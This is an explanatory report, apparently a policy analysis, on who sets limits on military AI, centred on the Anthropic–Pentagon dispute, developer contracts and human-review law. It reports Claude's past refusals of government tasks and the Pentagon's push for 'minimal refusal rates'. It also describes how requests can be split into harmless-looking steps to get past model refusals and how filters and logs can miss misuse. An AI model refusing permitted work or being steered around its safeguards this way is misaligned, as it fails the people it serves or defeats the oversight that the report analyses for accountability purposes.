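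Lawyers disagree about how much of this a person must do. The Pentagon's law of war manual states that these duties fall on people, not weapons, so a weapon never has to make a legal judgment as long as the person using it can reasonably expect lawful results. Critics reply that nobody can judge an attack without knowing its time, place and target. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict.

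The two sides might agree about a drone that hunts radar stations in a desert for two hours, but they would probably disagree about one that does so across a populated province for two weeks. Part of the dispute is about what counts as an attack. If launching the drone is the attack, the commander judges proportionality once for the whole mission. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to be able to judge the proportionality of each one, and a long mission without contact with the drone becomes very hard to justify.

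In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues say it is unresolved how armies can uphold these principles when they use algorithms for targeting. They also ask who decides what the law means when a company and the military read it differently. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's own lawyers would mostly decide, since American courts have generally declined to review targeting decisions.

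### Geneva agrees to write rules

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the conference did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

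The decision does not yet change what an army may do. The talks work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a text, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The experts also have to agree on what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The draft text of December 2025, as Dorsey and colleagues quote it, describes systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Much will depend on whether that covers a drone whose supervisor could intervene but doesn't.

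### The Senate's proposal

Congress came closer to legislating in 2026 than it had before. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9.

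The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another Democratic proposal, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. It would write the directive's human-judgment standard and reviews into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. It would also require the department to record system failures and near misses, and forbid it to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

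Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. The draft would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard the Pentagon already applies to weapons it calls autonomous. The Arms Control Association thinks the committee largely endorses such weapons. The committee's text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

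One part of the Senate text does look stricter than the directive. It would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The directive allows autonomous weapons that no operator can override after launch, and the Senate text seems to rule out at least some of these. But the Senate text would not require anyone to approve a strike.

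The Senate draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg. This ban resembles Anthropic's other limit, but the Arms Control Association considers the ban less specific than the protections in rival Democratic bills.

None of this was law by 8 December. The House and Senate both released versions of the defence bill that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the versions still differed. An earlier House version required the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons but did not set a standard in the same way as the Senate committee's language. That language will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass it in the same bill and the bill becomes law.

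Even then, someone would have to enforce the standards. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### European rules on civilian decisions

The EU AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a supervisor can understand their capacities and limits, notice when they behave abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret their output correctly. The supervisor must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name.

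Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to review each decision, so an official who monitors the system and can intervene could satisfy it. The exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help a European supplier in Anthropic's position.

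Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it is closer to a rule about individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

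The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 therefore still covers a case in which a bank employee nearly always follows the score.

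### American rules on refusals

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states require human review of particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to assess claims, but only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. Neither law requires this for approvals, and Anthropic likewise waives its human-review requirement for favourable decisions.

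Federal law also requires private insurers that run Medicare plans to have a doctor or another suitable health professional review any denial based on medical necessity. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself, and these plans cover well over half of Americans with health insurance from an employer.

A doctor's name on a denial doesn't prove that the doctor considered the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The California and Arizona laws set no minimum time, so a regulator challenging such a review would have to argue that a doctor can't exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds.

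California's privacy regulations are broader. From January 2027, covered businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or housing, must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. These rules don't apply if a person is properly involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, but the regulations don't require that the person have enough time to do this.

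An older law requires the Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified doctor or psychologist complete the medical part of an initial disability review. Congress did not write it with AI in mind, but it would make a benefits office with no human supervision hard to run lawfully in the United States.

### Britain and Utah loosen the rules

Some governments have relaxed their rules on human review so that organisations can automate more. Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, offer human intervention and provide a way to contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so a lender gains much more freedom than a disability benefits office.

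In practice, this moves human review from before the decision to after it, so someone who doesn't challenge the decision because they assume the computer was right gets no review.

Utah went further in a narrower field. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah can temporarily relax its rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with the state. The safeguards are fairly substantial:

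- The system may renew about 190 common drugs, but not start new ones. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections.
- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone.
- The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.
- Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

A renewal is a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and running out of it can harm patients. The main danger is that something has changed since then. For example, a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may need a lower dose without knowing it.

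There is little published evidence that the system is accurate. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 496 of 500 urgent care cases (99.2%), but that test preceded the pilot and involved a different task. The 250 reviews per class are more relevant, but they can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no unsafe renewals among 250, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals could still include 1,200 unsafe ones. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every error, but doctors in experiments miss some. Continuing to check a random sample would narrow the uncertainty with little extra work.

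### What would be lawful without the developers' rules?

The table compares some uses that developers restrict with what US law would allow if those restrictions disappeared.

| Use | Developer's rule | US law without that rule |
|---|---|---|
| A drone selects and attacks radar stations with nobody able to stop it | Anthropic forbids it | Lawful if the attack complies with the laws of war. Pentagon policy adds a senior review, which it can waive |
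| An agency searches purchased location records of millions of Americans | Anthropic forbids it as mass surveillance | Largely lawful as the government reads the law |
| An insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary with no human review | Anthropic and OpenAI forbid it | Unlawful in California, Arizona and private Medicare plans, but not everywhere |
| An employer rejects a job applicant with no human review | Anthropic and OpenAI forbid it | Lawful in most states if it does not discriminate |
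| A bank refuses a mortgage with no human review | Anthropic and OpenAI forbid it | Generally lawful if the bank gives its reasons and does not discriminate |
| A system renews a prescription with no human review | Anthropic and OpenAI appear to forbid it | Generally unlawful, but allowed in Utah's pilot |

The developers' rules therefore add the most in weapons, surveillance, hiring and lending. They add little to insurance denials in California, where the law already requires a doctor to review them. The President's June memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this doesn't cover the legal surveillance that Amodei was worried about.

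The law also gives affected people remedies that company policy normally does not. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can sue the employer, and a patient in California can complain to the state regulator. Neither can normally enforce Anthropic's usage policy, because it is an agreement between Anthropic and its customer.

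## What did other developers agree to, and can their limits be enforced?

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and Google say they still have limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the public wording on weapons adds little to what the law already requires, and a developer has few ways to find out whether the military is following its limits on a classified network.

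### The terms each developer accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI accepted first. A defence official confirmed on 23 February, four days before Anthropic's deadline, that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not comment, and its contract is not public. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude.

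Google followed in late April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a clause saying that the AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...". The clause mentions target selection, so it sounds broader than Anthropic's limit. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the quoted text does not define "appropriate".

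According to Tom's Hardware, Google's contract also gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If Google thought a weapon had too little human oversight and the Pentagon disagreed, the Pentagon's view would presumably prevail.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, and mentions no limits. *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

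Congress apparently knows little more about the contracts than the public does. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details of them beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies terms it had not offered Anthropic.

| Developer | Date | Permitted use | Known limit on autonomous weapons | Is the text public? | Can it refuse a use? |
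|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported 23 February | "All lawful use" | None | No | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Signed 27 February | "All lawful purposes" | May not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Some clauses | It says it controls its own safeguards and can end the contract after a breach |
| Google | Confirmed 28 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate oversight | Only quotations in the press | It has no veto over lawful operations |
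| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None | No | Unknown |

### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the others. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines", including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause it quotes is much narrower, forbidding the Pentagon to use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". American law and policy rarely require a person to control each attack, so the clause adds little to existing prohibitions.

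The contract might add more if the rules became looser. OpenAI says it refers to the laws and policies as they stood in February, so later changes would not weaken it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control gives no date. The President has since ordered a revision of the directive, and a government lawyer could argue that "Department policy" means the policy in force at the time.

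The surveillance clause is stronger, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it on 2 March. The original version banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The amended version bans deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data the government buys. That covers the practice Amodei objected to, so buying a border county's phone location records to look for smugglers would probably breach OpenAI's contract. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

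But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance. If analysts searched the same records for foreign agents and came across thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to monitor them. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

Much of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon remains secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section, though the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which might have one.

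### Exceptions for government customers

Developers set different rules for the military than for everyone else. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, but OpenAI's national security rules allow some work on targeting, as well as intelligence operations and offensive military operations.

These exceptions are fairly new. OpenAI banned all "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, according to Biddle. Some exceptions are unavoidable if a developer works with a military, since a model that refused to discuss airstrikes would be useless to an air force. But the public usually can't read the exceptions, though it can read the ordinary rules.

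### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI published its Principles for National Security Partnerships on 8 July 2026, more than four months after it signed the Pentagon contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that they also apply to that existing work. The company commits itself to four principles:

1. It supports government uses of AI that benefit people. It accepts that protecting people can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and leaves those decisions to governments that are accountable and follow the law.
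2. It gives priority to partners that share its values, mainly the United States and its democratic allies. Being an American ally is not enough by itself.
3. It wants AI to strengthen democratic institutions and avoid concentrating power, so it will help courts, auditors and lawmakers understand the technology.
4. It wants AI to support human judgment in national security and law enforcement, with people remaining accountable for the outcome.

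The company then lists four kinds of use it will not support. One is mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. The definition also covers retaliating against people for exercising their rights, fabricating evidence, and inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage someone. Monitoring everyone might not count as "unauthorized or unconstrained" if a new law allowed it with a few safeguards, so on this point the principles look weaker than the amended contract.

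OpenAI also rules out high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment. A model may not decide, or automatically trigger a decision, that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, detention or surveillance. The other two exclusions cover the use of force without appropriate human judgment and the evasion of legal duties or oversight, including helping with war crimes or circumventing elections.

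For uses of force, OpenAI requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It recognises that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to step in, and it promises to look beyond whether a person is "nominally in the loop". But it says appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", provided people make an informed decision about the limits beforehand. It gives extra scrutiny to systems that automate much of the targeting process, examining how close they are to the use of force and whether people can manage them effectively.

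These statements are compatible if the decision that matters is the one to launch. An officer who studies the area for an hour and then launches a weapon within tight limits may exercise more judgment than one who approves a strike every ten seconds. But OpenAI also wants the system to allow real judgment "during the act of decision-making", and OpenAI doesn't say whether that act is the launch or each attack.

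OpenAI expects its rulings on particular projects to answer such questions over time, and compares them to case law. However, it promises to share these precedents only "with the company". Courts publish their judgments so that people can criticise them and predict future ones. An officer planning a new weapon could not look up what OpenAI had decided about a similar one.

The principles are also company policy, not contract terms. OpenAI says "sustained or systemic misalignment" may lead it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership. But when it explained how it could leave the Pentagon contract, it mentioned only a breach by the other side. The published clauses don't show whether OpenAI could withdraw over a use that broke its principles but not the contract.

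### One drone swarm under different rules

Suppose an officer sends 40 drones after mobile missile launchers. She marks a square ten kilometres on each side, gives the drones 90 minutes, and tells them to strike any launcher of a particular type. An AI model classifies the vehicles in the drones' video and assigns a drone to each one it identifies as a launcher. The model could easily mistake a water-well drilling truck for a launcher, because the two look very similar when the truck's mast is folded down.

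The officer might have to approve each strike, or she might have only 20 seconds to call it off. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can intervene after launch. The table applies only if the attack is lawful and the model can run wherever the swarm needs it.

| Rule | She approves each strike | She can call off each strike | Nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exclusion | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
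| OpenAI's principles | Allowed after scrutiny | Depends on whether 20 seconds is enough | Possibly allowed |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Google's contract clause | Allowed | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| "Any lawful use" alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic's exclusion depends on whether a person has a role in the individual attack. Its chief executive objected to weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely", which suggests that a chance to call off each strike might be enough. But if the model finds 30 vehicles in ten minutes, the officer has 20 seconds for each. She might notice a school bus but would probably not recognise a drilling truck. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee such operators at least five seconds, according to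 Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That minimum would prevent the worst rubber-stamping, but it would not help an officer who needs more than 20 seconds to recognise a drilling truck.

OpenAI's principles depend more on the quality of the officer's judgment. They could rule out the hurried version over a farming district, where she has no real chance to tell a launcher from a drilling truck. But they could allow an attack in an empty desert by a swarm that nobody can stop, if she knows from recent photographs that the only trucks there are launchers. Anthropic would forbid the desert attack even though it is much less likely to kill a civilian.

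OpenAI's approach suits the actual risk better but is much harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether the photographs were recent enough and whether she understood how the model fails. An outsider could at least check Anthropic's rule by asking whether anyone was able to stop the drones.

The contract clause is looser than either. The swarm would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. That normally triggers a senior review, but the review does not require a person to control each strike, so the clause would probably not apply. OpenAI instead relies on hosting its models only in data centres, not on drones, to prevent the version of the swarm that nobody can stop. A jammed drone would lose contact with the model too.

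### Contracts and approvals

A contract can prevent misuse by people who intend to obey it, which matters in a large organisation where most people follow the rules. Pentagon lawyers can reject a project because a clause forbids it, and an analyst who gets an improper order can cite the same clause.

However, to enforce a contract, the developer has to learn of a breach on a classified network and then prove it with evidence it may not be allowed to show anyone. OpenAI names termination as its remedy, but ending a contract during a war would be a drastic step. A supplier would also have reason to fear the consequences, because the government declared Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute about contract terms.

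A developer could instead demand to approve each use beforehand. In theory, this would be the strongest protection, because it could stop a forbidden use before anyone was hurt. But the developer would have to trust the military's description of the use, and no army would wait for a company's permission during combat. No developer is known to have this right, and Google's contract excludes a veto over lawful operations.

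Approving whole projects is more realistic. OpenAI promises a set process for applying its principles to new opportunities, which could catch a plan to build the drone swarm months before anyone launched it. The process would work less well when a use changes gradually. Suppose OpenAI approves a tool that ranks drone footage for analysts. A year later, officers under pressure might send the highest-ranked footage straight to the strike planners, with no new project for OpenAI to review.

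### Refusals and filters

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it works even on an isolated network that the developer can't monitor. It could stop an officer who openly asks for a list of protesters to arrest.

Relying on the model to refuse works poorly when a request looks harmless. If a model receives 30 photographs and the instruction "rank these vehicles by how closely they match the reference image", nothing in the request shows whether the result will go to an analyst or to a drone. Someone could also split a forbidden task into harmless steps, and the model can't check a claim that an officer will review its answer. The model may also refuse legitimate work at a bad moment. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's past refusals of government tasks against Anthropic, which gives other developers a reason to train models that refuse less.

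The Pentagon seems to have wanted that. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required OpenAI to supply national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon blacked out the corresponding passage in the contract of 27 February, so outsiders can't check whether it contains the phrase.

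Filters, which developers also call classifiers, are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They can block a request immediately and detect patterns that no single request reveals, such as 50,000 searches for the movements of people in one American city. A developer can update a filter without retraining the model. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its filters and other safeguards, while Google has agreed to adjust its own at the government's request.

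Even a good filter produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose the military makes 10 million requests a month, of which 100 break the contract. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take about eleven full-time reviewers. Either the Pentagon or OpenAI could afford that, but the reviewers would need security clearances and enough knowledge of each operation to judge the flagged requests.

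A filter also can't detect what happens after the model answers. The video and the alerts would be the same whether the officer examined each vehicle for five minutes or the drones struck immediately. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's claim in February that its system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. In its July principles, the company accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

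### Hosting, engineers and logs

With cloud-only hosting, the model runs in a data centre and users reach it over a network. Nobody can install the model on a drone, and the developer has a place to run its filters. A developer that also controls the servers can switch the model off, but cloud hosting does not always give it that control. Anthropic's models also reached the Pentagon through cloud companies, and Anthropic had no access to them once they were installed.

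OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require its models to run on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could direct drones that stay connected. A two-second delay hardly matters when the target is a parked truck. The military could also ask the model to write target-recognition software, test it, and load it onto the drones. Such software doesn't have to be a frontier model. Biddle cites a New York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones that use machine learning on Nvidia chips.

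OpenAI's engineers can see things that filters miss, and its contract allows the company to send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer who helped connect a model to a drone control system would know what the system was for and whether an officer could stop it. She might object early enough to get the design changed.

But she would see only the projects she worked on. She could not tell colleagues without clearances what she saw, and those colleagues might include the executives who decide whether to end the contract. Her main job would be to help the military use the product, so it would be awkward for her to report her hosts for misusing it. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", but it has not said that they approve operations or can stop them.

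Audit logs record who asked the model what, how it answered and what happened next. They could show whether human review was genuine, which the other methods mostly can't, but they can't stop a strike. If the log of the swarm showed that the officer approved 30 vehicles in a row after about three seconds each, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that she had examined them. The log could also show how often officers rejected the model's suggestions. It wouldn't record a decision made over the phone, or what an officer was thinking while she looked at a picture for a minute.

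Logs are useful only if someone independent reads them. On a classified network, that would usually be a government inspector or a congressional committee. OpenAI promised $5 million in training, support and credits for oversight bodies in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions. The findings would stay with government officials, and OpenAI says that it should not itself oversee the government. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves OpenAI relying on government officials to check whether the government keeps its promises to the company.

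Together these methods could make some violations difficult. A general who wanted to use OpenAI's model for mass surveillance might have to get past lawyers, a project review, the model's refusals, a filter and a company engineer. The methods are much weaker against a permitted use that people supervise badly, because only the logs and perhaps an engineer would reveal the problem.

### "Humans will always make final decisions"

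The war with Iran was the first large test of how the US military supervises frontier models. It began on 28 February, the day after the government's ban on Claude. *Statement for the Record* (Cooper, 2026) reports that American forces carried out more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Claude was part of the system at the time. Axios reported that the military had also used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

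Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference may matter less than it seems, because analysts may never look at a building that no software flags.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In April he repeated that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

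Cooper's statement is plausible. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the usual process at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Software may help find a target, but staff must then nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, decides whether to strike. The whole process may take only a few minutes for a target that appears during the fighting. Shanahan worried that pressure to find more targets could make the approval a formality.

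Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another panellist, estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day left about 70 seconds for each decision. Spreading the strikes evenly over 24 hours would give 86 seconds, but both figures apply only if one person approved all the strikes in a row on the day itself. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war. The pace is a reason to ask how long the reviews took, but it isn't enough to work out the answer.

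One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The evidence so far points to human error, though many people suspected AI. The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary investigation suggested the military had used outdated targeting data. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists before a conflict. The Decoder reports that investigators later found the military had missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier.

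The strike is therefore weak evidence against AI targeting, but it also shows how little Cooper's assurance guarantees. If his account is right, a person made the final decision to hit the building, apparently without knowing it was a school. Requiring human approval does not ensure that the person approving a strike has the necessary information. Shanahan thinks AI could have helped by comparing the target list with newer sources, such as public maps that showed a school.

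According to Biddle, Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike. Outsiders can't check which targets the software suggested, how many suggestions officers rejected, how long they took to decide or how often the suggestions were wrong. Feldstein mentioned a reported error rate of about 10% for Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, but he knew of no figure for Iran. Cooper's statement could be true whether officers rejected a third of the suggestions or none.

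OpenAI and xAI now face the same problem. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI's principles require extra scrutiny of systems that perform critical targeting functions, but its July announcement of them does not mention Maven or explain how the company would review it.

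### Employees' objections

Employees can sometimes impose limits that a contract lacks. In 2018 Google worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System. Staff protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

The same tactic failed in 2026. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work on these terms, and the company confirmed the deal the next day. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This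 reply mostly repeats the wording Turner criticised and does not address his point that Google can't enforce it.

The outcome may have been different partly because the Pentagon had alternatives. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms by late April, so if Google had refused, it would have lost business and the military would still have had a frontier model.

In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear whether staff pressure played a part. The decision keeps Google's engineers from building a swarm, but Google's April contract still lets the Pentagon use Gemini for work on one if the Pentagon considers the human oversight appropriate.

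Less is public about objections inside OpenAI. Some of its employees backed Anthropic in court. The company says it held listening sessions while writing its principles and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It does not report what they said or what changed as a result. It has answered outside critics by pointing to its red lines and its control over its own safeguards.

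Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals. She told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". But she also worried that private companies had gained the power to make decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails should constrain its army.

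## Should the developer or the government set the limits?

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But that does not oblige every company to help with whatever the government decides. These two points were often conflated in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Both sides also tended to overlook other ways of setting limits, such as legislation, independent testing and treaties.

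### Emil Michael's scenarios

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has made the fullest case for the government. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), an online technology magazine, he said Anthropic's contract contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". One of those things was using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He had a point, because planning strikes is ordinary work for a military, and a supplier unwilling to support it should probably find other customers.

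Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing such deals, but Rosen notes that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the July 2025 agreement.

During three months of talks, Michael tested the terms with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while the soldiers sleep, and only an automated laser can shoot them down in time. In another, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. The planned Golden Dome missile shield would have to do this partly from space, where no person could aim the weapon. Michael says Anthropic offered an exception for each scenario. He replied that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

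Anthropic disputes Michael's claim that the military would have had to phone the company for further exceptions. A spokesperson called a similar account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version. But even in his version, Anthropic was willing to make an exception for the missile, so the scenario is weak evidence that the company's limits would have left the country undefended.

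Michael is right that a contract can't list every future use, but a general rule can cover uses nobody has thought of. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships from its senior review, and a contract could have included the same exemption. In February, the Pentagon told reporters that a human would stay in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, even though it couldn't know what crises the next 20 years would bring. It is harder to agree on who should decide whether a rule covers a borderline case.

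### Who answers for a war?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, bases its case for government authority on accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, his colleague O’Neill (2026) argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable under the Constitution.

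If the air force bombs the wrong town, Congress can hold hearings and voters can remove the president's party, but voters can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His limits are fairly popular, but another chief executive might refuse to help defend Taiwan because of his company's sales in China. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It writes in its national security principles that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors".

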